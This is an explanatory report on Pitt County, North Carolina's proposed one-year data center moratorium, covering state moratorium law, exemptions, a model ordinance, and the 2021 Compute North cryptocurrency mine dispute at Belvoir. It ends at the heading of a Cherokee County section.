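# The proposed one-year freeze on data centers in Pitt County, North Carolina

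## The October 2026 vote and the law on temporary freezes

Pitt County is in eastern North Carolina, and its county seat is Greenville. In October 2026, its elected board of commissioners voted unanimously to schedule a public hearing on a one-year moratorium on new data centers. A moratorium, or freeze, is a local ordinance that temporarily stops officials from accepting or approving applications for some kind of development. Weston (2026) reported in *Temporary freeze on data centers could soon take effect in Pitt County* (Public Radio East, 20 October) that the vote followed heavy lobbying by people who feared that very large projects would move into the county's unincorporated areas, the land outside any city or town.

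In October 2026 the board voted to hold a public hearing on a proposed ordinance, but the vote did not put a freeze into effect. State law requires a hearing before a county can adopt a pause of this length. A search of news reports and county web pages on 6 December 2026 found no draft of the ordinance, no hearing date and no result. The board could have adopted, shortened or dropped the freeze by then.

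The exact date of the vote is uncertain, but it was most likely 19 October 2026, the third Monday of the month and the day before Weston's report. Pitt County's *Public Hearing Notice* (2026) announced a zoning hearing for 16 February, and Pitt County (2025), in a summary of the board's July 2025 meeting, recorded the approval of minutes from 16 June. Both dates were also third Mondays. The pattern has exceptions, since the July 2025 meeting fell on a Tuesday. The worked dates below assume 19 October.

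The unanimous vote to hold a hearing is weak evidence of how the commissioners will vote afterward, because a commissioner who doubts the freeze can still vote to hear from the public about it. Unanimous votes on land-use matters are also fairly ordinary for this board. At a meeting in July 2025, the nine commissioners then in office split five to four over an appointment to the airport authority and seven to two over their own agenda, but passed every zoning motion without dissent.

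### What a data center is, and why so many counties are discussing them

A data center is one or more buildings full of networked computers that store and process data, with the power and cooling they need. *Durham Board of County Commissioners Approve Data Center Moratorium* (Jones, 2026) reports that Durham County's deputy manager gave residents much the same definition. Email, bank records, streaming video and hospital files are all stored in data centers. A data center can be as small as a room in an office block. A hyperscale data center, the kind that the biggest technology companies run, can fill several warehouse-sized buildings.

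A data center's electricity use matters more to neighbors and utilities than its floor area. Engineers measure its demand in megawatts. One megawatt is a million watts, roughly the average draw of 800 American homes, so a 100-megawatt site uses about as much power as 80,000 homes. Nearly all of that power ends up as heat, which operators remove with noisy fans and chillers or by evaporating water. Most sites also keep diesel generators for power cuts and run them occasionally to test them.

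Artificial intelligence has increased demand for data centers because its models take a lot of computation to train and run. To train a large model, a company runs thousands of specialized chips together for weeks or months, and a single top-end chip can draw about a kilowatt. Once the model is in service, every question a user sends requires more computation on similar chips. Companies therefore want more buildings, with more power for each, and they look for cheap land near high-capacity transmission lines, much of it rural.

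A cryptocurrency mine houses computers that run the calculations that create and record a digital currency. Like a data center, it has racks of machines, loud fans and a heavy electrical load, and many local rules treat it as a kind of data center. A 2021 dispute over a mine proposed at Belvoir led to a change in Pitt County's zoning.

By the time Pitt's commissioners voted, many other North Carolina communities had paused new data centers or were considering it. In April 2026, CityView's *Fayetteville hits pause on data center ordinance* (2026) listed Kings Mountain, Canton, Boone, Wendell and the counties of Chatham and Gates as places that had enacted moratoria since the start of the year, with seven more communities considering one. Two months later, *Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments* (Thomae, 2026) found that communities of all sizes, from Charlotte, the state's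 largest city, to the small city of Boiling Spring Lakes, were blocking new data centers as AI drove a surge in demand. In August, residents of neighboring Greene County asked their commissioners for a freeze and pointed to a recent discussion of one in Farmville, a town in Pitt County, according to Neuse News' *Residents urge Greene County commissioners to consider data center moratorium* (2026). Greene's commissioners took no action and set no date to return to the subject.

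### Who controls which land

Whether a Pitt County freeze would stop a project depends first on where the project is. In North Carolina, a city or town that has its own zoning ordinance applies it inside its limits, and the county usually makes the rules for unincorporated land. A freeze that the county commissioners adopt therefore has no force in Greenville, where about half of the county's people live, or in Farmville and any other town with its own zoning. Each decides for itself whether to allow a data center, which is why Farmville's separate discussion mattered.

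State law lets a town apply its zoning to a belt of land outside its limits, called its extraterritorial jurisdiction. The belt can extend up to a mile, or farther for larger cities with the county's consent. Town of Elizabethtown's *An Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium on Development Approvals for Data Centers* (2026), a draft freeze from another part of eastern North Carolina, addresses inquiries about sites both in the town and in its extraterritorial area. People who live in such a belt have county addresses, pay no town taxes and can't vote in town elections, but the town's zoning applies to the land around them. A Pitt County freeze on "unincorporated areas" would probably not cover these belts, even though they lie outside town limits.

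Some towns leave zoning to their county. In April 2026, residents of Rural Hall, in Forsyth County, asked why their council had not passed a freeze. Mayor Terry Bennett answered that the town had no legal power to pass or enforce one (Laissle, 2026). Rural Hall has no zoning ordinance or planning department of its own, so Forsyth County had the final decision on a data center case there, and the town could only pass a resolution against it. Any Pitt County town that leaves its zoning to the county would likewise depend on the commissioners' decision.

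The unincorporated land under county zoning includes a large industrial tract in the Belvoir and Carolina townships. At their July 2025 meeting, the commissioners rezoned 3,319.59 acres there, a little over five square miles belonging to the timber company Weyerhaeuser, from rural agricultural and rural residential use to general industrial. The state's economic development partnership had identified the tract as a potential "megasite," a site big enough for a very large employer. Pitt County recorded that the land would get sewer service without voluntary annexation by Greenville, which keeps it under county rules. If Greenville annexed it, the city's zoning would replace the county's, and a county freeze would no longer apply.

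Nothing on record connects the megasite to a data center. The industries the commissioners named when they rezoned it were advanced manufacturing, life sciences, pharmaceuticals, medical devices, food and agriculture, and logistics. Still, residents worried about "massive infrastructure projects" might have in mind a large industrial tract like this one, with utilities on the way. Work on the site has continued. In May 2026, Greenville Utilities, the city's public utility, approved an agreement with the county for grants toward studies and some site preparation for water and gas, according to its *May 2026 Board Notes* (2026).

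As that agreement shows, a data center needs more than zoning approval. A utility has to supply the power and water, and the state decides how utilities may charge very large customers and which tax exemptions data centers receive. A state energy task force included both of those state subjects among the ones it chose for further work in February 2026, according to a report from the North Carolina Governor's Office. The commissioners can temporarily refuse to process applications to build on the land they regulate, but they cannot freeze these utility and state decisions.

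### What the state lets a county pause, and for how long

Local governments' power to adopt temporary moratoria comes from a single section of the state's planning law, North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 160D-107. Moratoria*, which the legislature enacted in 2019 and last amended in 2020. The moratoria can cover "any development approval required by law," from building permits to permission to divide a tract into lots.

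Under the section's one exception, a county may not impose a freeze in order to write new plans or rules for residential uses. *Hit the Pause Button* (Lovelady, 2023), a guide from the University of North Carolina's School of Government, which advises the state's local officials, explains that the restriction depends on the purpose of the freeze. A county cannot freeze new apartments while it writes stricter apartment rules, but it can apparently freeze all building, including homes, if it has run out of sewer capacity. The exception does not apply to a freeze on data centers.

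The statute sets no maximum length for a freeze. Its length must be reasonable in light of the conditions that prompted it, and it may last no longer than the county needs "to correct, modify, or resolve such conditions." Whether one year is too long depends on how much work the county has to do and how long that work takes, which is why the ordinance has to include a schedule.

### Notice and hearing

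The procedure a county must follow to pause development depends on whether the pause lasts more than 60 days. For a pause of 60 days or less, the board must hold a hearing and publish notice of it in a local newspaper at least seven days beforehand. For a longer pause, or an extension that brings the total to more than 60 days, the board must follow the ordinary procedure for changing zoning rules. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Procedure for adopting, amending, or repealing development regulations* requires the county to publish notice of the hearing once a week for two successive calendar weeks, with the first notice appearing 10 to 25 days before the hearing. That count excludes the day of publication and includes the day of the hearing.

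Pitt County's proposed one-year freeze falls under the longer procedure. If the board voted on Monday 19 October and the first notice ran the next day, the earliest lawful hearing date was Friday 30 October. For a hearing on the first Monday of November, the 2nd, the county had to publish its first notice by 23 October. For one on the third Monday, the 16th, it could publish the first notice on any day from 22 October to 6 November. For comparison, Charlotte planned to move from council discussion to council action in four weeks. Staff slides for a council committee show that the council had discussed the plan on 11 May, with a public hearing scheduled for 26 May and council action for 8 June (City of Charlotte, 2026).

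The statute also lets a board skip the notice and the hearing where there is an "imminent and substantial threat to public health or safety." Pitt's commissioners did not use this exception, and they probably could not have justified it for buildings that nobody had started.

Surry County, in the northwest of the state, used both ordinary procedures in turn. Its commissioners adopted a 60-day pause at the start of June 2026. They had no applications before them and wanted to be ready, according to Public Radio East's *Surry County enacts 60-day data center development moratorium* (2026). In July, during that pause, they extended it to two years, again unanimously, as reported in Public Radio East's *Surry County enacts two-year data center development moratorium* (2026). Starting with a short pause is faster because it requires only a week's notice, and it keeps out new applications while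 the county prepares the hearing for the longer one. As far as the record shows, Pitt's commissioners sought the one-year freeze without adopting a short pause first, so new applications could still come in meanwhile.

### What the ordinance must contain, and the Gates County text

Four written statements have to be in the ordinance on the day the board adopts it:

1. The problems that make the freeze necessary, the alternatives that the county considered, and why it found them inadequate.
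2. The approvals that the freeze covers, and how pausing them will help with those problems.
3. An end date, and why the county reasonably needs that much time.
4. The work that the county will do during the freeze, with a schedule.

Pitt's draft has not appeared publicly, so the best guide to what it might contain is Gates County's *An Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium on Development Approvals for Data Centers*, a one-year freeze from another county in the northeast of the state. Other governments have evidently used this text or its source. Elizabethtown's draft of June 2026 follows it almost word for word, and even refers to what "the Board has observed," although Elizabethtown has a town council and no board. Pitt's attorneys may have started from the same template or written their own.

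The Gates ordinance bars the county from accepting, processing or approving applications for these approvals:

- special use permits
- conditional use permits
- rezonings
- building permits, except for interior renovations that neither add capacity nor affect the building's outside appearance or noise
- any other development approval that the law requires

A zoning ordinance divides land into districts and lists the uses that each district allows. Some uses are allowed by right, and approving them is an administrative decision under the North Carolina General Assembly's definitions. Officials establish the facts and apply objective standards, and they cannot turn a project down because the neighbors dislike it. Other uses need a special use permit, which a board grants only after a hearing and a finding that the project meets set standards. Conditional use permit is an older name for the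 same thing, so that entry in the Gates list is mostly a precaution. If a district does not allow a use at all, the developer can ask for a rezoning, which moves the land into a different district, or for a text amendment, which changes the ordinance so that the district allows the use.

Pausing rezonings adds the least, because a board of commissioners can already refuse a rezoning. Pausing building permits adds much more, because every data center needs one, even on land where the use is allowed by right and the county would otherwise have no ground to refuse. The final catch-all entry covers site plans, zoning permits and the division of land into lots. How much each of these would matter in Pitt depends on which districts already allow data centers and on what terms, rules that date from the 2021 change.

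The Gates freeze applies to the "establishment, construction, erection, alteration, or expansion" of any data center, cryptocurrency mine or other "high-impact data processing facility." It defines none of these terms and sets no minimum size. Read literally, it would stop a hospital from adding a server building. Weston described the Pitt proposal as covering new data center development, which leaves open whether the owner of an existing facility could expand it.

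The text meets the four requirements unevenly. It describes the problems in some detail: strain on the electrical system, noise from cooling equipment and generators, water use, hazardous materials and electronic waste, and a poor fit with farming districts. It considers two alternatives, relying on existing permits and making immediate zoning changes, and rejects both because neither would include noise limits, setbacks or standards for utility capacity. It also sets a specific schedule. County staff would study the impacts in months one to four and draft rules in months four to six. Workshops and planning board meetings would fill months six to ten, and the commissioners would hold hearings and vote by month twelve. State law restricts down-zoning, a change that reduces the density or the uses allowed on a piece of land, which could limit the permanent rules they adopt.

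The third statement is the weakest. The statute requires an explanation of why the county needs the time, but the Gates text states only that the duration "is reasonably necessary to address the identified problems." A lawyer defending it would have to argue that the twelve-month schedule is the explanation. That is a decent argument, but a second sentence in the ordinance explaining the duration would have made it unnecessary.

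The posted copy of the Gates ordinance also leaves the adoption and expiry dates blank, and other accounts disagree about when the county passed it. Charlotte's staff dated it to June 2025, while CityView placed it after the start of 2026. If Charlotte's staff were right, a one-year freeze would have expired by the summer of 2026 unless the county extended it. If CityView was right, the freeze would still have been in force when Pitt's commissioners voted.

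### Which projects escape

A freeze does not catch everything already under way. Unless there is an imminent threat to public health or safety, section 160D-107 exempts:

- a project that holds a valid building permit
- a project whose special use permit application the county has "accepted as complete"
- development under an approved site-specific vesting plan, a detailed plan that guarantees the owner the existing rules for a period of years
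- development on which the owner has already spent substantial sums in good faith, relying on a valid approval
- a subdivision plat, the map that divides a tract into lots, if the county accepted it for review before the call for a hearing

Someone outside these five groups who submits a complete application before the freeze takes effect has partial protection. The applicant still has to wait, but the state's permit choice rule applies once processing resumes. If the regulations change while an application is pending, that rule lets the applicant choose whether the old or new version governs it.

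Because of these exemptions, the October vote may matter even if the commissioners never adopt a freeze in the form they proposed. In a hypothetical case, the board calls the hearing on 19 October and adopts the freeze on 16 November, effective immediately. One developer had a complete application on file on 12 October, a week before the board called the hearing. Another filed on 26 October, a week after the call, and county staff accepted the application as complete on 9 November. Neither developer has a decision on 16 November.

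| What the developer applied for | Complete on 12 October, before the call | Filed on 26 October, complete on 9 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subdivision plat | Exempt | Paused |
| Special use permit | Exempt | Exempt, on the wording of the statute |
| Building permit or other approval | Paused, with a choice of old or new rules afterward | Paused, with a choice of old or new rules afterward |

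The date of the call decides the outcome only in the first row. The words "prior to the call for a hearing" appear in the statute after the reference to subdivision plats, and Lovelady's guide applies them only to plats. Any plat the county accepted for review after the October vote would therefore be open to a freeze, even though the county had not yet adopted one. The exemption lets the first developer finish dividing the land, but a data center on one of the new lots would still need a building permit, which the freeze could delay. A company that builds on a single existing parcel does not need a plat, so the exemption would not help it.

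A project that needs a special use permit is exempt from the freeze if the county has accepted its application as complete, and the statute does not require that acceptance to come before the call for a hearing. The vote therefore gives every developer with a site in mind several weeks' warning of the freeze, and a well-prepared company can use that time to file and secure an exemption. Much then depends on county planning staff, who decide when an application is complete. If the second developer's application had lacked a traffic study and staff had not accepted it until 20 November, the project would have lost its exemption, and the developer and the county might well have gone to court over whether the study was necessary.

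The bottom row may matter most in the long run, because a developer who files a complete application before the freeze begins can wait out the year and then build under the old rules. The county's first big data center could therefore avoid having to meet the noise, water and setback standards written during the freeze. If the county issues the building permit before 16 November, the project is exempt from the freeze. The statute does not authorize officials to set applications aside during the weeks between the call and the adoption.

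It is unclear whether Pitt County had or received any data center applications in those weeks. If no developer had applied, as in Surry, the gap did the county no harm. If one had, the freeze might have little effect on the project that prompted the lobbying.

The Gates text exempts development that "has received a valid development approval" before the ordinance takes effect. This is narrower than state law, which also covers special use permit applications that are complete but undecided. A county ordinance cannot narrow an exemption granted by the legislature, so in a dispute the statute's longer list would prevail over the Gates text.

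### Extending a freeze, and fighting one in court

A county can renew or extend a freeze only if it has taken "all reasonable and feasible steps" that it promised in the original ordinance and new facts and conditions warrant more time. The extension needs its own set of the four statements, including an account of the new facts and conditions. If Pitt adopted the Gates schedule but held no workshop in months six to ten, it would have trouble extending the freeze in month twelve, even if its rules were unfinished.

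Whether Surry's extension meets the second condition depends on how strictly it is read. Officials there said they wanted more time to research the effects of data centers while proposals kept appearing around the state. The county attorney told the commissioners that they would also have to appoint a steering committee, and suggested that its members visit a data center and talk to power providers and environmental officials. These are sensible steps, but it is less obvious that anything had changed between early June and late July, since the county had adopted the first pause in response to the same statewide surge. A challenger could say that Surry knew in June everything it relied on in July. The county could answer that the new proposals elsewhere were new facts, and that nobody expects a board to finish studying the subject in sixty days.

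Anyone "aggrieved by the imposition of a moratorium" can ask a state court for an order that stops the county from enforcing it. The courts must schedule an expedited hearing and give the case priority, including on appeal. Otherwise, a one-year freeze could expire before a developer's lawsuit reached a judge. The county has the burden of proving that it complied with the procedural requirements. The statute describes these as the requirements "of this subsection," but that subsection covers court review and contains almost none for a county to meet. Lovelady takes the phrase to mean the statutory requirements for moratoria in general. That is surely the sensible reading, though a county with a defective notice might argue for the literal one.

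In April 2026 the developer of a planned data center in Chatham County sued over that county's yearlong freeze, arguing that it violated the state law on moratoria (Dixon 2026, *Developer Fights NC County's Data Center Moratorium*). Residents who want a freeze have no equivalent option, because the right to sue belongs to people whom a moratorium harms. Section 160D-107 also does not require a board that has called a hearing to adopt the ordinance afterward, or even to vote on it.

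## The cryptocurrency mine proposed at Belvoir in 2021

Pitt County added its first zoning entry for large data centers in September 2021 because Compute North, a company from Eden Prairie, Minnesota, wanted to build a cryptocurrency mine near Belvoir Elementary School, northwest of Greenville. Five weeks later the company gave up the site after parents and neighbors opposed it, but the entry stayed in the ordinance. *Mining for Cryptocurrencies, Extracting from Communities?* (Ihuka, 2024), a master's thesis in geography at East Carolina University, gives the fullest account of the dispute.

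NC Policy Watch explained in January 2022 that Compute North provided space, power and cooling for cryptocurrency-mining computers and charged individual miners a fee, but did not mine currency itself. At Belvoir, the company planned to buy 20 acres, lease another 30, and install 89 shipping containers full of computers with a total demand of 150 megawatts.

Accounts of the cooling equipment differ. Ihuka gives 14 industrial fans for the whole site. The online magazine Southerly reported that Jeff Jackson, the company's vice president for site development, told a local broadcaster that each container needed 10 fans, which would make 890 in total. Jackson's figure is much more plausible, because each container would have drawn about 1.7 megawatts.

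### How much electricity 150 megawatts is

If the mine had drawn 150 megawatts all year, it would have used 1,314,000 megawatt-hours (150 megawatts × 8,760 hours). A North Carolina household uses roughly 12 to 13 megawatt-hours a year, so the mine would have used as much electricity as 101,000 to 110,000 households. Pitt County has about 70,000 households.

That is an upper limit, because no facility runs at full power every hour. Mining companies also say they can shut down quickly when the grid is short of power. At 90 percent of full power, the total falls to about 1.18 million megawatt-hours, enough for 91,000 to 99,000 households.

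Southerly repeated an estimate from officials in Big Spring, Texas, where Compute North had another site, that 25 megawatts could supply between 4,500 and 10,000 homes. At that rate, 150 megawatts would supply 27,000 to 60,000 homes, far fewer than the other comparison gives. The Texas estimate works out to 2.5 to 5.6 kilowatts per home, which is closer to what a house draws on a hot afternoon with the air conditioning on. A North Carolina home draws about 1.4 kilowatts averaged over the year. The higher figure is useful for sizing wires and substations, but the average is the right one for comparing a year's consumption.

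### From the first inquiry to the zoning change

Accounts differ on how Compute North came to Pitt County. Greenville Utilities told Ihuka that the company had called unexpectedly to ask about available power and later returned with more serious questions about sites. The county's planning department did not know about the company's talks with the utility and believed that the company had approached the department first. The Association of Mexicans in North Carolina, which opposed the project, said that the utility and the Greenville ENC Alliance had brought the company in. The alliance is a public-private partnership that recruits industry to the area.

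These accounts could all be partly true. Jackson told the commissioners that the company first met county staff on 30 June 2021, and the utility's attorney later told NC Policy Watch that its board had discussed Compute North in a closed session that July. None of this shows who first suggested Belvoir. According to Chris Padgett, a senior manager at Greenville Utilities, Belvoir was chosen at least partly because the company needed to be near a transmission line.

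Because the ordinance did not list large data centers as a use, the company had to ask for a text amendment before it could ask for a permit. On 18 August the planning board, whose members the commissioners appoint, voted unanimously to recommend adding "Data Processing Facility (Large Scale)" to the ordinance's table of permitted uses. Compute North applied for a special use permit for such a facility on 20 September, a week before the commissioners approved the amendment on 27 September.

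Ihuka's text says the planning board acted on 27 September, but the timeline at the end of the thesis says it was the board of commissioners. The timeline must be right, because a planning board can only recommend changes to the ordinance. Pitt County's *Zoning Ordinance* lists the amendment under 28 September, perhaps because it took effect that day.

The new category's name did not mention cryptocurrency. The planning department told Ihuka that it was an umbrella term that included mining, while some of Ihuka's other interviewees thought it deceptive. There is no evidence that anyone chose the wording to hide the project, and the term was accurate but incomplete. But it left people uninformed, including at least one commissioner who voted on it. Tom Coulson said three weeks later that he had known nothing about this kind of business when the board approved the change, and had never envisioned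 anything so large. Jackson pointed out that the company had attended the September hearing and that neither the commissioners nor the public had asked any questions.

### Notice and the open house

On 4 October the county mailed notices of a permit hearing to the owners of adjacent property. It had to notify owners within 500 feet of the site, and it also put up a small sign in a cotton field across from the school. The school itself was outside the 500 feet, but sources disagree about how far outside:

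| Who gave the distance | Distance from the site to the school |
| --- | --- |
| Ihuka | Within half a mile (2,640 feet) |
| A co-owner of part of the site | 2,000 feet |
| Commissioner McLawhorn | 1,000 feet |
| Southerly | "A few hundred yards" |

Some of the gap may come from measuring to different points, such as the edge of the property or the nearest container. The distance matters because, outdoors, the sound level from a single compact source falls by about six decibels each time the distance doubles, so the difference between 1,000 and 2,000 feet is easy to hear.

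The sign and the notices were in English. Of the school's 377 students, 54 percent were Hispanic, 34 percent Black and 9 percent white. Molly Holdeman, whose daughter was a student there, called the number on the sign, and a county representative told her about a public comment session at a fire station on 13 October. She and other mothers printed flyers in English and Spanish and handed them out in the school's carpool line.

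The event turned out to be an open house that Compute North had organized, with posters, maps and catered food but no time set aside for questions. Southerly reported that about 40 people arrived with Holdeman's group, while one of the residents Ihuka interviewed remembered 25 or 30. The residents rearranged the chairs and started asking questions anyway. The company had not brought an interpreter, so the husband of Lucy Fox, another mother, interpreted for the Spanish speakers.

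Kristyan Mjolsnes, Compute North's vice president of marketing, later told Southerly that nobody had informed the company that it needed an interpreter, and that it sent out information in Spanish the "very next day." That is hard to reconcile with Jackson's statement at the hearing five days later that the company intended to have bilingual materials ready by 1 November. Perhaps it had translated only a short list of questions and answers by the time of the hearing.

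Mjolsnes and Jackson stressed that the company did not have to hold an open house, and Jackson said the company had sent invitations well beyond the required radius. Ihuka found that the planning department thought informing the community was mainly the company's job, while the company thought it was the job of the department and perhaps the county's economic development office. Both had met their legal duties, but neither had taken responsibility for explaining to several hundred families what a cryptocurrency mine was.

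### The hearing of 18 October

The commissioners had to treat the permit hearing somewhat like a trial. Pitt County's *Land Use & Zoning* explains that witnesses at an evidentiary hearing testify under oath and that the board may consider only evidence about whether the project meets the ordinance's standards. If the applicant shows that it does and the opponents offer no factual evidence against it, the board has to grant the permit, even if the project is unpopular.

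Jackson told the board that the project would bring more than $50 million in investment, $3 million a year in taxes and 20 to 30 well-paid jobs. Elsewhere the company said it would create 27 permanent jobs and 300 in construction. The tax figure seems too high for an investment of about $50 million. North Carolina counties generally charge property tax at less than 1 percent of value, so $50 million of property would yield less than $500,000 a year, and $3 million would require more than $300 million of taxable property. The customers' computers could conceivably have made up the difference, but mining computers lose value quickly, so the tax on them would have fallen too.

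One of the seven co-owners of part of the site spoke in favor of the project, noting that Greenville Utilities, the county's planners and its economic development office had all welcomed it. The co-owner argued that the school was too far away for noise to be a problem and attributed some of the opposition to a "not in my backyard" attitude.

Padgett testified that Greenville Utilities had enough capacity to serve the site without harming its existing customers or future development. He said the utility took no position on land use, but the application file included a letter from the utility about the project's benefits to its electric system and customers, and an email confirming that it had signed a power agreement with the company. Padgett was in a good position to know whether the lines and substations could carry the load, but his employer stood to sell a lot of electricity. One opponent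 said that Compute North would become the utility's largest customer by 50 percent.

Most of the objections were about noise. Ihuka reports that the county's noise ordinance set limits of 55 decibels in residential areas and 75 in industrial ones, and the company had submitted a consultant's noise assessment. Jackson accepted that noise was the main problem the company had to solve. Coulson said his military training had taught him how a constant low drone could wear people down, and he thought the residents' concern was valid.

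Other speakers objected to the mine's energy use, the late notice, the lack of Spanish materials, and the choice of a largely Black and Hispanic community. One resident said Jackson had admitted at the open house that he did not know who lived in Belvoir. The resident also told the board that state environmental officials had warned of a possible civil rights complaint if the company did only the minimum to involve the community, and that such a complaint could put the county's federal funding at risk. Commissioner McLawhorn, who represented the area, said it disturbed him to see such a large facility proposed for a poor Black and Hispanic community, and that it belonged in an industrial area. He said that he would not support it, and neither would Commissioner Perkins-Williams.

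The board voted seven to one to continue the hearing on 1 November and to take further evidence only from acoustic experts. This was a sensible way to deal with the noise dispute, because residents' fears about sound levels would carry little weight as evidence without expert support. But two commissioners had already announced their positions. North Carolina law requires board members to keep an open mind in this kind of case, so Compute North might have used those statements in an appeal if the board had refused the permit.

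### The withdrawal

Jackson withdrew the application when the hearing resumed on 1 November, so the experts never testified. He cited "a significant amount of miscommunication" and confusion about the company and its industry. He denied that the company had chosen the site because a marginalized community lived there, and presented the withdrawal as proof of the company's commitment to equity. He also urged the commissioners to read about the benefits of cryptocurrency for people without bank accounts and for families who receive money from relatives abroad.

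Southerly asked Mjolsnes whether the opposition had caused the withdrawal. She answered that the company wanted its projects to be welcome and would look for sites "more aligned with the community's feedback." The opposition very probably was the cause. The company had a power agreement and a utility willing to testify for it, and it kept looking for land in the same county, so neither the price of power nor a change of plan seems to explain why it left Belvoir. It also hoped to break ground somewhere in eastern North Carolina early in 2022, which a long appeal would have made impossible.

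The commissioners never ruled, so the case did not establish how much noise they would accept or how close to a school they would allow a mine.

### What Ihuka's thesis adds

Ihuka used the idea of procedural justice to judge whether the process had been fair. On this view, a decision is fair only if the people it affects have a formal right to speak and get information and resources early enough to take part as equals.

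In the summer and fall of 2023, about two years after the dispute, Ihuka interviewed 14 people: three residents, three leaders of organizations that had fought the project, and eight people involved in the decisions. Ihuka chose some for their roles and found others through referrals. Ihuka also used documents, including the minutes and videos of the hearings, the permit application, emails between officials and residents, and reports in Greenville's newspaper, the *Daily Reflector*. Ihuka then coded the interviews and documents for recurring themes.

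The thesis concludes that the company made some effort to be open, but not enough for people to understand the project. It also concludes that residents had ways to take part, but late notice and the lack of Spanish put many at a disadvantage, and that most community members thought the process unfair. Ihuka accepts that the county met its legal duties on notice, and that nothing required officials to involve the public while negotiating with a company.

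The documents support the first two conclusions well, because the dates, the 500-foot radius and the absence of an interpreter do not depend on anyone's memory or opinions. The third is weaker as a statement about Belvoir as a whole, because it rests largely on three residents and three opposition leaders, and people tend to refer a researcher to others who agree with them. Some of the interviewees' details are also guesses. One said at least 75 percent of the neighborhood did not speak English, while another put the share at the open house at about 30 percent.

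Ihuka shows convincingly that a project of this size could pass through two public votes in Pitt County before the people living near it had heard of it. But the thesis studies a single case, so it cannot show how often such disputes happen or whether earlier notice would have changed this one. Better information might have calmed some residents or brought out more opponents sooner. The thesis also cannot show how loud the mine would have been, since the company never built it.

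### Greenville's vote and the end of Compute North

Compute North next looked for land inside Greenville's zoning jurisdiction, where the county commissioners had no say. The Greenville ENC Alliance requested a text amendment to create two land uses, "modular data processing facility" and "data processing center," and the city's planning and zoning commission approved it in December 2021. Uconda Dunn, the alliance's vice president for business development, told WRAL TechWire that the change would create opportunities for growth in technology.

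Jill Howell, who monitors the Tar and Pamlico rivers for an environmental group, objected to how the zoning change came about. In Sound Rivers' *Pitt County residents push back against cryptocurrency mining facility* (2022), she said that zoning changes driven by particular industries often lead to bad projects that benefit only those industries. In Pitt County, a company needed a new zoning category, and officials wrote one before there was much public debate about whether the county wanted that kind of development.

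On 24 January 2022 the city council approved the change by four votes to two. The change allowed modular centers only on industrial land of at least 35 acres, with wider buffers, setbacks from homes and noise limits. The company now promised to invest $55 million, slightly more than it had proposed for Belvoir, and to create 15 permanent jobs, about half as many. Greenville Utilities still expected to supply it with 150 megawatts, the same amount as at Belvoir.

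Tony Cannon, the utility's general manager, told the council that the utility had enough capacity and planned to sign a five-year power agreement. He said the company's payments could help pay for upgrades to the city's infrastructure. He also said that customers like this one needed "a whole other accounting system" so that they would not push up rates for everyone else. Even when a utility has enough capacity, other customers can end up paying part of the cost of serving a very large one. The public could not examine the terms, because the utility's board had discussed the company in four closed sessions in 2021 and its attorney declined to release the minutes while negotiations continued.

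Councilwoman Monica Daniels, who voted no along with Rose Glover, said everyone who supported the project was affiliated with it in some way. Councilman Rick Smiley responded to objections about climate change by saying the council's vote would not affect global warming and that members should weigh the benefits to the city, the county and the utility.

Opponents then asked the city for something close to a moratorium. According to the City of Greenville's *Environmental Advisory Commission Minutes* (2022), the commission voted unanimously on 5 May to recommend that the city pause the zoning change until a thorough environmental study was complete. The commission was purely advisory and had four members at the time, with three seats vacant. There is no sign that the council acted on the request.

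The project seems to have stopped for financial reasons. On 20 May 2022, NC Newsline reported that Compute North had put its Greenville plans on hold because of uncertainty over energy costs. The price of Bitcoin had fallen by 47 percent between November 2021 and late January 2022. Compute North filed for bankruptcy in September 2022 and later sold its sites elsewhere to other firms. It does not appear to have built anything in Pitt County.

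### The county's rules since 2021

The entry that Compute North requested was still in the county's ordinance as of its November 2025 revision, though the commissioners had changed it twice. In January 2022, ten weeks after the withdrawal, they removed large data centers from the uses allowed in the rural residential district, revised the standards and clarified the definition. The definition now includes cryptocurrency mining as an example and "Data Center" as another name for such a facility. It covers facilities on one or more acres and excludes smaller ones that are incidental to another use.

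It is unclear whether the January change would have kept Compute North out of Belvoir, because Ihuka's thesis is inconsistent about the site's zoning. Its map and text put the site in the rural agricultural district, where the ordinance still allows data centers on certain conditions. But its timeline refers to the permit "as required in the Rural Residential district," where the ordinance no longer allows data centers.

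The county made a more important change in August 2022, when it began requiring conditional zoning instead of special use permits for the uses likely to have the largest effects, including data centers. Under conditional zoning, the owner asks the commissioners to rezone the land for one particular project, with conditions attached. Because that is a legislative decision, residents can object simply because they don't want the project, without the acoustic experts that the Belvoir parents needed in 2021. A majority of the commissioners can then refuse the project without finding that it fails a set standard.

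They would still have to find out about a rezoning in time. The county mails notice to property owners within 500 feet, the same distance that left out the school, but it also posts a sign and publishes a notice in the newspaper. At the hearing, each side gets a total of three minutes to speak.

A large data center also has to meet these standards:

- Equipment and structures must be at least a quarter of a mile from any church, school or residence, and 50 feet from the edge of the site.
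- Nothing except power lines and poles may be taller than 35 feet.
- The applicant must submit a noise study by an acoustical engineer, and the facility must comply with the county's noise ordinance and not disrupt neighboring uses.
- The electric utility must approve the connection before installation.
- If equipment stands idle for a year, the county may order the owner to remove it. If the owner has disappeared or gone out of business, the landowner becomes responsible.

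The quarter-mile rule is the strictest of these. It bars data centers from a circle of about 126 acres around each house, more than twice the area of the Belvoir site. Because homes are scattered along most of the county's rural roads, the rule leaves few places for a data center other than very large tracts. The standards do not limit water use or total electricity demand, or set separate noise limits for night and day.

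The ordinance is also inconsistent. The written standards require conditional zoning in all five districts that allow data centers: rural agricultural, general commercial, heavy commercial, light industrial and general industrial. But the table of permitted uses requires it only in the first three. For the two industrial districts, the code in the table allows county staff to issue a zoning permit if the project meets the standards, without a hearing or a vote by the commissioners. A developer would rely on the table, and North Carolina courts tend to read unclear zoning restrictions in favor of the landowner. The county would point to the written standards, which state that a data center "must be approved as a Conditional Zoning District."

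This could matter a great deal for the Weyerhaeuser megasite, which lies in the general industrial district and is big enough to satisfy the quarter-mile rule. The freeze the commissioners proposed in October 2026 could stop a project there that county staff might otherwise have to approve, and give the county time to correct the table. The county may not be able to remove data centers from the ordinance altogether. *Pasquotank Commissioners adopt 12-month data center moratorium* (Layton, 2026) reported that officials in Pasquotank County believe state law probably prevents an outright ban.

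## Cherokee County: noise, power, water and taxes at a working data center

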